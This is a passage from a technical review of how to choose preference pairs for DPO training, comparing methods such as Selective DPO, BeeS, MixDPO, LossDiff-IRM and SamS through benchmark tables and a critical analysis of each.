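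Leaving out difficult pairs can also remove a skill. Mistral-7B scored 40.7% on the maths benchmark GSM8K before preference training, 30.4% after DPO on all pairs and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Many of the discarded pairs involved mathematics, and the model also stopped giving answers in the required format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower after Selective DPO than after DPO on all pairs.

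### Wrong labels or too little capacity

Gao and colleagues concluded that wrong labels are not the main reason difficult pairs do harm. When they flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of Argilla-7k and trained Mistral-7B again, performance still dropped once the model reached those pairs.

This test rules out only the possibility that most of the labels were wrong. If a quarter of those pairs were mislabelled, flipping all of them would correct that quarter and make the other three quarters wrong. A comparison on UltraFeedback is more informative because it flipped labels only where the reward model ArmoRM disagreed with them. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama. Correcting labels this way therefore produced little of the improvement that Selective DPO did, although the reward model will have missed some errors and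 introduced others.

The pairs suggest that both explanations are partly right. Around the 60th percentile of validation loss, where Mistral's performance began to decline, the examples in the paper have correct labels but need skills that a 7B model may lack. One task is to add two long numbers, and another is to translate from Japanese into Filipino. In one of the examples with the highest loss, by contrast, the task is to punctuate a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response only adds the punctuation, while the chosen response adds a long description of the route. The paper's appendix describes the hardest examples as "likely mislabeled", which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion from the flipping test.

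Validation loss probably mixes these cases. The scoring model learned from other pairs in the same dataset, so a high loss means that a label conflicts with what the model learned from them. The label may be wrong, or it may express a valid but uncommon preference. In the easiest Argilla-7k examples, the rejected responses are gushing, childlike and full of giggles, but one of the hardest examples has a chosen response in a similar style.

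The best evidence that model capacity matters comes from training Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, from the easiest pairs to the hardest. Performance peaked after 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model. If wrong labels were the only reason difficult pairs hurt performance, the best share should not depend so much on model size, unless larger models are also less affected by them. The exact percentages are less reliable than the trend, since each is the peak of a curve fitted to scores from ten runs, with ArmoRM as the judge.

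Difficulty also depends partly on the model. A 7B model gained somewhat less from a 3B model's ranking of the pairs than from its own. Zhang and colleagues, who rank pairs by their influence on validation data, find that a pair that helps one model may harm another, and that pairs with moderate influence work best.

### Combining external and implicit margins

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) also favour easy pairs in *Less is More*, but they do so because labels are noisy. Their theory treats a reward as a weighted sum of features and assumes that each label depends on the true reward gap plus a random error. Weights fitted to such labels come out too small, an effect the paper calls parameter shrinkage.

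Suppose the true gap is 2, so the better response should win 88% of comparisons. If the error is equally likely to be +2 or −2, the better response wins 98% of the time with the +2 error and 50% with the −2 error, or 74% overall. The gap that best fits 74% is 1.05, about half the true value.

Keeping only pairs with large observed gaps has the opposite effect, because those pairs are more likely to have errors that favour the chosen response. In this example, the pairs with an error of +2 have an observed gap of 4, so training on those alone would give the same fitted gap, twice the true value. Selection can therefore overcorrect, and Deng and colleagues say that training still needs regularisation or early stopping.

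Their method, BeeS, combines two margins. The external margin is the difference between a strong reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. For the implicit margin, they train a 3B model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and use it to score the rest. A small scorer is reasonable because implicit margins from 1B and 3B models were strongly correlated. Implicit and external margins were only weakly correlated, and some pairs with large positive implicit margins had strongly negative external ones. Gao and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4's rating gaps overlapped heavily between pairs with low and high validation loss.

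BeeS converts each margin to a probability between 0 and 1 that the label is right, by cutting off extreme values and rescaling the rest. It then combines the two probabilities:

$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.97. A pair with 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.69, the same as one with 0.6 on both. The formula therefore favours pairs on which the two sources agree, and would probably leave out both A and B if the pool had enough pairs with two large margins. It assumes that the sources' errors are independent, which won't be true if, for example, both favour long responses.

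Deng and colleagues compared different parts of each ranking by training Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs at a time. GPT-4 judged the outputs on summaries (TL;DR), dialogue (HH) and, for the UltraFeedback runs, AlpacaEval instructions.

| Pairs kept | TL;DR (%) | HH (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest external margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margins near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
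| Most negative external margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Neither margin is reliable alone. Keeping the pairs with the largest implicit margins did much worse than random selection on the summaries, and keeping those with the largest external margins did slightly worse on the dialogue data. BeeS beat random selection on all three datasets.

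The next experiment kept 6,000 pairs, 10% of UltraFeedback, and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. It also used a version of the dataset in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote all the responses.

| Pairs used | Original responses, base model (%) | Original responses, instruct model (%) | Llama responses, base model (%) | Llama responses, instruct model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
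| Largest external margins | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| BeeS | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| All pairs | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

BeeS beat the full dataset by 1.4 to 4.1 points and a random subset of the same size by about 5 to 10. On the original responses, adding the external reward model hardly improved on using the implicit margin alone. The gain over the full dataset was 8.0 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct but only 0.2 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which fits the finding that larger models can use more difficult data.

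### Keeping the smallest implicit margins

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, instead recommend keeping the difficult pairs, which they define as the 10% with the smallest implicit margins. They compute the margins with a public, preference-trained 8B Llama-3 model, using its SFT version as the reference, and then train a different model on the selected pairs. The same scores can be reused for several target models without being recomputed.

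The table shows length-controlled win rates for Tulu-3-8B-SFT after DPO on four datasets. It includes Selective DPO, cut to the same 10% budget.

| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

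Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins did best or tied for best on every dataset, but beat random choice by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 test instructions, a win rate of about 18% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points if each comparison counts as a win or a loss. No single difference is convincing, although all four are in the same direction.

Qi and colleagues also trained reward models based on Gemma-2-2B and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher. Keeping the pairs with the smallest margins gave overall scores 1.3 to 4.0 points above random selection, but beat the full dataset only on SHP. On Skywork, training on these pairs instead of the full dataset raised accuracy on difficult chat questions from 68.9% to 77.9% but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 83.5% to 61.4%. Selective DPO should favour roughly the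 opposite pairs, but it also beat random selection overall on all four datasets, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

The theoretical argument for keeping pairs with small margins uses the weight in DPO's gradient, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. This weight is larger for a pair with a small margin than for one with a large positive margin, so Qi and colleagues conclude that the model can learn more from the small-margin pair. They also use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about which response is better. The table compares the two.

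| Implicit margin | Weight as a share of $\beta$ | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| +0.5 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The weight keeps rising as the margin becomes more negative, although Qi and colleagues state that it is highest at a margin of 0. They set negative margins aside because well-labelled pairs should not have them, but they rank pairs by the signed margin, not its absolute value, so pairs with negative margins come first. If the scoring model is reasonably accurate, many of those pairs will be mislabelled. Entropy does peak at 0, but it is the same at +2 and −2, so it supports keeping the pairs with margins closest to 0, not those with the lowest margins.

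For example, suppose 10% of the labels in a pool are wrong, and margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 for correct labels and −1 for wrong ones. Among the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, about 61% would be mislabelled.

The pair weights also come from the scoring model rather than the model that will train on the selected pairs. The model to be trained starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of $\beta/2$ for every pair. Its pair weights begin to differ only as it learns, and they may not follow the scoring model's ranking.

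Deng and colleagues' experiments with 2,000 pairs directly test the rule. Training on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins lowered the UltraFeedback score to 37.0%, compared with 82.9% for a random subset. Pairs with margins near 0, which are preferable according to the entropy argument, gave scores 3 to 6 points below those of a random subset on the three datasets.

The training losses help explain these results. The loss fell as quickly on pairs with the most negative margins as on those with the most positive ones, but stayed high on pairs with margins near 0. The model therefore learned the most negative pairs easily, and they did harm because it learned the wrong preference from them. This also means that Gao and colleagues' explanation may not cover every pair with a high validation loss, because such a pair doesn't necessarily exceed the model's capacity.

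### Imitating the chosen response when the gap is small

Pairs with nearly equal ratings may be poor comparisons but still contain good responses. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, therefore keep these pairs and change the loss. Their method, MixDPO, measures a pair's difficulty by the gap between the ratings that come with the dataset, which takes almost no computation.

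They first divided UltraFeedback into three parts by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 random pairs from each. The model trained on pairs with large gaps had the highest win rate, and the one trained on pairs with small gaps had the lowest. Training was also slower with small gaps, and the model separated the chosen and rejected responses less clearly.

MixDPO first applies DPO to the pairs with larger rating gaps, from largest to smallest, and then applies SFT to the chosen responses in the remaining pairs. On UltraFeedback, the SFT stage covers the 7,387 pairs with a rating gap below 0.5. SFT doesn't train the model to make the rejected response less likely, so it avoids the likelihood displacement that DPO can cause when the two responses are similar.

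| Model | Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 5.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 3.9 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-7B | MixDPO | 7.7 | 6.7 | 10.2 |

GPT-4.1 judged the responses here, so the scores are not comparable with those in Gao and colleagues' paper. MixDPO improved the length-controlled win rate for both models, but Llama's Arena-Hard score fell by 3.8 points. Llama's raw win rate is also more than twice its length-controlled win rate, which suggests that long responses account for much of the raw rate.

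Pang and colleagues also compared MixDPO with stopping after the DPO stage. Adding SFT on the small-gap pairs raised Llama's length-controlled win rate without lowering the raw win rate much. Imitating any set of good responses might have helped, so this doesn't prove that the small-gap pairs are especially useful. A developer could check by running the SFT stage on an equal number of chosen responses from large-gap pairs.

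Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 moved 18,653 pairs to SFT and lowered Llama's length-controlled win rate from 14.4% to 6.5%, below ordinary DPO. Raising it to 1.5 moved 30,653 pairs and lowered the win rate to 3.8%. SFT therefore seems to suit only the pairs with the smallest rating gaps. Two poor responses can also have a small gap, such as ratings of 3 and 2, so developers should set a minimum rating for responses used in SFT.

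In another comparison, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Selective DPO scored only 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO and about 29% for MixDPO. A score that low looks more like a failed training run than an effect of leaving out difficult pairs, but it does show that Selective DPO needs retuning for a new model.

### What happens when the rating gap changes

Rating gaps and label errors are usually correlated, so results from ordinary datasets can't separate their effects. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail et al., ICLR 2026) removes the errors by assuming access to an oracle, a reward model that is always right. The study defines difficulty by the reward gap and tests its effect in reward-model training, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt.

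Easier pairs gave better results in all three, especially for smaller models. Training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on everything. The advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy, so wrong labels can't be the only reason to prefer large gaps. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They prove that larger and more consistent reward differences reduce the error in estimating a reward model's loss, and find that filtering by these differences also helps DPO. Both studies measure difficulty by external rewards, so neither supports keeping large implicit margins in particular.

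Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, found a much smaller effect in experiments they ran in 2024. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct through three rounds of DPO. In each round, GPT-4o scored the model's responses and one from GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 6. They varied the minimum gap between the chosen and rejected scores. They measured the model's win rate against GPT-4o, and the model started at 31.7%.

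| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average chosen score | Average rejected score | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 6.0 | 0.9 | 38.1 |

The results differ by at most 2.4 points, although the smallest dataset has about 1% as many pairs as the largest. One pass through 1,815 pairs takes only about 57 updates at the study's batch size of 32. Each setting had a single run, and a raw win rate in this study has a standard error of up to 1.9 points, so the peak at a gap of 3 may be chance. The mix of pairs also changed with the gap. GPT-4o wrote the chosen response in about 30% of pairs at gaps of 1 and 2, and in 35–38% at larger gaps.

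The quality of the chosen responses may explain why Tsai and colleagues found so little effect. Their chosen responses scored close to the maximum in every run, and only the rejected ones got worse. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* likewise found that widening the gap added at most 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same. In a fixed dataset such as UltraFeedback, pairs with a large gap usually have better chosen responses too. Easy pairs may therefore have done better in Pang and colleagues' three-way split partly because they gave the model better responses to imitate. A developer who selects by rating gap should compare the chosen ratings of the kept and dropped pairs.

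### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The most direct conflict is between Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues, who both selected 10% of UltraFeedback. Deng and colleagues kept the pairs with the largest implicit margins and gained about 7 points over random choice, while Qi and colleagues kept those with the smallest and gained about 1. The target models and training settings differed, but the scoring models are a more likely cause of the conflict.

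Deng and colleagues scored pairs with a model that had just been trained on pairs from the same pool, so a strongly negative margin meant that a label contradicted the pool's usual pattern. Qi and colleagues used a model that had been trained separately on preferences, and its margins may have had little to do with whether these labels were right. If so, keeping the lowest tenth was close to drawing at random, which would fit the small gain. A developer can check a scoring model by measuring the share of held-out pairs that have a positive margin. If the share is close to 50%, the ranking contains little information about the labels. If it is much higher, the pairs with the lowest margins probably include many of the labeling errors.

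Label noise matters most at the negative end of the ranking. A developer with clean labels, such as programs that pass or fail tests, can keep more high-loss pairs, because a high loss is then more likely to mean the model lacks a skill. Model capacity matters more in the middle, where most labels are right and larger models benefit from more of the pairs. A larger model may learn a difficult skill, but it will still learn a wrong preference from a wrong label.

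How strictly to filter depends on the data budget. Selective DPO worked well when it kept half of UltraFeedback, but in Qi and colleagues' DPO runs it did no better than random selection when it kept 10%. Gao and colleagues also found that keeping too few pairs left only the simplest examples and lowered performance. BeeS, by contrast, worked with 10%, perhaps because it also required a large external margin. A pair can have a very low validation loss because its two responses differ obviously in style, and a large external margin makes it more likely that the chosen response is also better.

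The loss determines whether a difficult pair is worth keeping, because DPO needs a reliable difference between two responses, whereas SFT needs only one good response. Within DPO, $\beta$ also affects how much the model can learn from easy pairs. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes a pair's weight shrink more slowly as the log-likelihood gap between its responses widens. At the lower value, Deng and colleagues needed only 3,000 pairs to match the results of training on all the Llama responses.

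A developer who can compute both scores should therefore use them together. The table is a starting point based on these results, but no study has tested it as a whole.

| Rating gap | Implicit margin on held-out pairs | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Clearly positive | Keep for DPO |
| Large | Near zero | Try adding these, especially with a larger model or when they cover a skill the rest lack |
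| Large | Clearly negative | Read a sample, then correct or drop the mislabelled pairs |
| Small | Clearly positive | Keep only if length or style doesn't explain the margin |
| Small | Near zero or negative | Leave out of DPO, and use the chosen response for SFT if its rating is high |

Pair A, rated 9 and 8, has a small gap and a clearly positive margin. The model learned from other pairs how to order it, so the developer loses little by dropping it. Pair B, rated 9 and 4, is worth reading first. If the response rated 4 really is worse, B may teach the model something that the rest of the data does not. If the judge made a mistake, a filter based on ratings alone would have kept the error.

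## Scoring pairs for a particular model and rescoring them as it trains

An implicit margin depends on the model that computes it, whereas a judge's rating gap is the same for every model. If a pair's value also depends on the model, a developer has to score the pool separately for each model, and perhaps again as training changes that model. Influence scores are one way to investigate whether a pair's value varies like this, because they estimate how training on the pair would affect a particular model.

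### Influence for a preference pair

For a single response, the influence score is the inner product of the example's gradient and the gradient of the held-out loss. Zhang and colleagues put the DPO loss into this formula and leave out the Hessian. With $V$ held-out pairs, the influence of a training pair is

$$\text{IF}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\langle v,\;g_w-g_l\big\rangle,\qquad v=\frac{\beta}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\sigma(-m_j)\,\big(g_w^{(j)}-g_l^{(j)}\big)$$

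The vector $v$ is the average direction in which DPO would move the parameters if it trained on the held-out pairs. A positive score means a small step on the training pair should lower the held-out loss. The table gives scores in units of $\beta$ for a model with two parameters and $v=(1,2)$.

| Gradient difference | Margin | $\sigma(-m)$ | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
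| (1, 1) | +3 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 0.73 | −2.19 |

A score near zero can mean that the model has already learned the pair, as in the second row, or that the pair is unrelated to the held-out preferences, as in the third. Pairs with long responses should tend towards the extremes of the ranking, because the score is an inner product and DPO sums over tokens.

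### Why the middle third did best

Zhang et al. (ICLR 2026) drew 5,000 training, 3,000 validation and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B on ordinary dialogues, then trained each with DPO on the 5,000 pairs for five epochs. After each epoch, they computed each training pair's influence on the validation set and split the pairs into thirds. They then continued DPO from that checkpoint on each third separately and tracked the loss and margin on the test pairs.

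| Third of the training pairs | Test loss | Test margin |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest influence | Rose | Fell below zero |
| Middle | Fell steadily | Rose |
| Highest influence | Fell, then rose | Kept rising |

The loss and the margin can both rise, as they do in the last row, because they are averages. For a single pair, a larger margin always means a lower loss. But suppose two test pairs each have a margin of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.47. If one margin grows to 4 and the other falls to −1, the average margin triples to 1.5, but the average loss rises to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues said at the conference that high-influence data amplifies a few pairs and harms many others. The same patterns appeared when they used overlapping groups that each held 60% of the pairs.

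Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to noise in the validation labels, which they say adds an error to each score and makes the top and bottom of the ranking less reliable. But these errors make the middle unreliable too. If they were about the same size for every pair, a higher observed score would still mean a higher true influence on average, and the top third should have done best. More likely, the scores failed because influence predicts the effect of one small step, and the experiment took many steps on each third. The test loss on the top third did fall at first, as the scores predicted, but over many steps, pairs that all change the model strongly in the same direction can move it too far.

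The truncated influence function keeps pairs whose influence lies between a lower and an upper percentile. Researchers needed a similar upper cut-off when they ranked examples for image classifiers by gradient size.

### LossDiff-IRM

Exact influence needs a gradient for every pair, which took about ten hours for the 5,000 pairs on the 1B model. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace it with two scores that need only forward passes. The first, LossDiff, uses an auxiliary model trained on the validation pairs:

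$$\text{LossDiff}=\ell(\theta)-\ell(\theta_{\text{val}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the training pair's DPO loss, $\theta$ are the current model's parameters and $\theta_{\text{val}}$ are the auxiliary model's. If the auxiliary model were one gradient step away from the current one, LossDiff would equal the influence times the learning rate, to first order. In practice it is many steps away, but LossDiff still agreed well with influence. For the Qwen model, their linear correlation was 0.77 and their rank correlation was 0.80.

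The second score is the implicit reward margin (IRM), which doesn't use the validation set. Its correlations with influence reached 0.67 and 0.66 for the Llama model, but the linear correlation had dropped to 0.06 by the fifth epoch. The formula suggests that this happens because the margins grow. Early in training they are small, so every pair has a similar weight, and pairs with positive margins are mostly those that agree with the general trend. Later the model memorises its training pairs, and a large margin shrinks a pair's weight and influence towards zero. A developer who uses this score should therefore compute it early in training.

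The full method has four steps:

1. Train the model on the training pairs for a short warm-up, such as one epoch.
2. Train an auxiliary model on the validation pairs.
3. Compute LossDiff and IRM for every training pair, and keep the pairs that fall in the middle range of both.
4. Train the model again on the selected pairs, for two epochs in the experiments.

The two scores have different sources of error. LossDiff is affected by any peculiarities of the validation set, while IRM reflects whatever the model has learned from the training pairs, including wrong labels. Requiring a middling value on both excludes pairs that either score alone would have kept. After one epoch, the combined selection overlapped with the exact selection by 0.77 to 0.78, as a share of the smaller set, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for either score alone. By the fifth epoch, the combined figure was 0.67. Two unrelated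 selections that each keep 60% of a pool would overlap by about 0.60, so scores computed late in training may be little better than chance.

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into 48,908 training and 12,227 validation pairs. They measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to its SFT version's. The table shows the AlpacaEval results with DPO. All selections for a given model are the same size.

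| Model | Share kept (%) | All pairs (%) | Random (%) | GPT-4 rating gap (%) | Reward-model gap (%) | LossDiff-IRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 78.4 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64 | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64 | 67.1 | 64.0 | 67.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 56 | 73.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

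Zhang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 13.58%, or about 9 percentage points, over training on all the pairs, across four benchmarks and two preference losses. On Pythia-410M, where computing exact influence scores was feasible, selecting pairs by those scores reached 86.2% on AlpacaEval, so the approximate scores performed almost as well.

LossDiff accounted for most of the improvement in the larger models. Used alone, with 80% of the pairs, it gave Llama-3.1-8B a win rate of 84.4%. IRM alone, which cuts both ends of the implicit-margin ranking, gave 77.3%, slightly below the result for the full dataset, so it is not enough for a model of this size.

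Two details make the gains less certain. Zhang and colleagues call their win rate length-controlled, but they only tell the judge to ignore length, and their formula counts wins and half of the ties. Their results also suggest large differences between runs. Adding the validation pairs, 25% more data of the same kind, to Llama's training set lowered its win rate from 78.4% to 73.2%. Training Qwen on the validation pairs alone raised its win rate to 67.8%, about half of LossDiff-IRM's gain, although nobody had selected those pairs for quality.

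### Whether a pair can help one model and harm another

Selections for two models overlapped more when both models were from the Pythia family than when they were from different families. This fits the idea that a pair's value depends on the model, but some disagreement would occur anyway. LESS runs on the same model also disagreed when they used different warm-up data. To tell whether two models need different pairs, a developer would first need to know how much two selections for the same model differ.

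Training results are more direct evidence. Selecting by GPT-4's rating gap, which gives every model the same pairs, raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on Vicuna-Bench from 73.8% to 80.3% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 62.1% to 52.2%. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions, so each figure has a standard error of around 5 points. On AlpacaEval, which has about ten times as many questions, the same selection improved Llama's score by 2.7 points and made no difference to Qwen's.

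Training one model on another model's selection is a cleaner test. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a smaller model's ranking was still useful for training a larger one. Rankings from different models therefore seem to match broadly on which pairs are easy and which are probably mislabelled, but the point in the ranking where pairs stop being useful for training seems to vary by model. Scores from a related model are a reasonable first filter, but the developer should choose the cut-offs using the model being trained.

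### How far to trust the validation labels

LossDiff-IRM takes its direction from validation pairs with the same kind of labels as the training pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the validation labels by randomly flipping some of them and repeating the selection. The resulting AlpacaEval win rates are below.

| Validation labels flipped | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
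| None | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| 10% | 86.0 | 68.8 |
| 20% | 81.3 | 69.6 |
| 30% | 82.0 | 69.2 |
| 40% | 80.4 | 68.4 |
| No selection, all pairs | 78.4 | 63.9 |

The method still beat training on the full dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, but random flips are relatively easy to tolerate. Flipping a pair reverses its gradient difference, so if a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the average direction shrinks to about $1-2p$ times its clean length. At 40%, a fifth of the length remains and the direction is still right. With more than 12,000 validation pairs, the random part of the error mostly averages out.

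Systematic labelling errors don't average out. If the judge that labelled the data prefers long answers, the validation direction partly favours length, and training pairs with the same bias align with it. Removing the highest-scoring pairs may reduce the effect, but a held-out sample labelled in the same way can't reveal the bias. Zhang and colleagues also added 10,000 pairs from other sources to the validation set. This changed AlpacaEval win rates for three Pythia models by between −2.0 and +2.6 points, but the original pairs still made up more than half of the set. A safer check is to relabel a few hundred validation pairs by hand, or with a different kind of judge, and see whether the selection changes.

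### Choosing pairs within each batch

LossDiff-IRM scores the pool only once, after a warm-up. Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, followed the DPO losses of 16 pairs over 30,000 training steps and found that the pairs' relative difficulty changed. Their method, SamS, therefore chooses pairs throughout training. It treats selection as a contextual bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options using a description of each and gets feedback on its choices. Here the options are the pairs in a batch, and the descriptions come from the model's hidden states.

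Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a batch of 64 pairs and record their losses and hidden states.
2. Use these losses to calculate a reward for the pairs chosen in the previous batch.
3. Update two small networks. One learns to predict a pair's reward from its hidden states, and the other learns to predict the first one's error.
4. Add the two predictions for each pair in the current batch, with a weight on the second, and keep the 32 pairs with the highest totals.
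5. Update the language model on those 32 pairs.

SamS waits until the next batch to calculate the reward, so it needs no extra passes through the language model. The second network encourages exploration because it can raise the score of pairs whose rewards the first network underestimates.

The reward has two parts. The batch part compares the total exponentiated loss before and after the update:

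$$r_{\text{batch}}=\frac{S_t-S_{t+1}}{\max(S_t,S_{t+1})},\qquad S_t=\sum_{i=1}^{64}e^{\ell_i}=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big)$$

$S_t$ and $S_{t+1}$ come from different batches, so this reward depends partly on chance. If every pair in both batches had a margin of 0, each sum would be 128. Changing one margin in the second batch to −4 would raise $S_{t+1}$ to 182 and give the previous choice a reward of −0.30, even if that choice was good. All 32 chosen pairs also share one reward, so only an average over many batches can show which kinds of pair help.

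The other part of the reward is specific to each pair and is higher when the pair has a large implicit margin and when the chosen response has a low log-likelihood. The margin term steers SamS away from mislabelled pairs, and the likelihood term favours responses that the model isn't yet likely to generate. If the log-likelihood is summed over tokens, as in the DPO loss, the likelihood term also favours long chosen responses.

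Huang and colleagues compared SamS with DPO on all the pairs and with DPO on a random half of each batch. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 results for two of their four settings.

| Model | Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO, all pairs | 26.8 | 24.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO, random half | 25.2 | 23.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | SamS | 33.6 | 36.2 |
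| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO, all pairs | 40.3 | 37.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO, random half | 37.5 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | SamS | 42.2 | 40.5 |

The gain over a random half of the data is much smaller for Llama than for Mistral. Mistral's raw win rate rose by 11.3 points but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 6.8, which suggests that its answers became longer, as one might expect from the likelihood term.

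SamS also made training less sensitive to wrong labels. Huang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in Anthropic's HH data and trained Pythia-2.8B. Preference accuracy fell from about 64% to 58% with DPO, and from 67% to 64% with SamS. On SHP, it fell from about 68% to 64% with DPO, and from 70% to 68% with SamS. SamS also improved KTO, by 3.1 points on HH and 2.3 on SHP.

Because SamS chooses a fixed number of pairs from each batch, it must still train on at least eight bad pairs if 40 of the 64 are bad, and it must leave out at least 18 good ones if 50 are good. Filtering the pool first should help, and the experiments support this. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Selective DPO alone reached a length-controlled win rate of 41.7%. Applying SamS to its selection and keeping 75% of each batch raised this to 46.5%. Since a fixed selection did about as well alone as SamS did, these results don't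 show that SamS works because it adapts to the model. A developer could test this by recording which pairs SamS chose in one run and training a new model on those pairs in random order.

Another weakness of using one score is that it combines two kinds of difficulty. A pair may have a complex prompt but one clearly better response, or a simple prompt but two almost equally good responses. DECOPO, a method from ACL 2026, paces input complexity and output ambiguity separately, so a model can progress to harder prompts without also having to learn from less certain preferences.

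### Choosing pairs for a personal style

When a model is meant to write like a particular user rather than please people in general, the data usually consists of one text per prompt, written by that user, so the developer has to create the pairs. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose pairs based on how much a DPO step on each possible pair would improve the model's expected utility, a score for how well its text suits the user.

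If $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the utilities of the two responses and the policy is still close to the model that generated them, the first-order improvement is

$$\delta f\approx\beta\,\sigma(-\hat z)\Big[q_w\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big)+q_l\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat z$ is the pair's implicit margin under an earlier or auxiliary model. The expressions in round brackets are the changes in the two log-likelihoods that appeared in the analysis of gradient entanglement. Jin and colleagues then assume that the two gradients are at right angles and equally long, which leaves a score that needs no gradients:

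$$\text{score}=\sigma(-\hat z)\,(q_w-q_l)$$

The assumption is doubtful for responses that share much of their text. With gradients of (1, 0) and (2, 1) and utilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the square bracket equals −1.4 because both responses become less likely, yet the simplified score is positive. Subtracting the pair's average utility, 0.4, from both utilities removes most of this conflict, and it is allowed because adding a constant to every utility doesn't change which policy is best. The bracket then becomes $\tfrac12(q_w-q_l)\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. Preferring a large utility gap is therefore reasonable even when the gradients overlap, but the simplified score is too high for pairs whose gradients are nearly equal.

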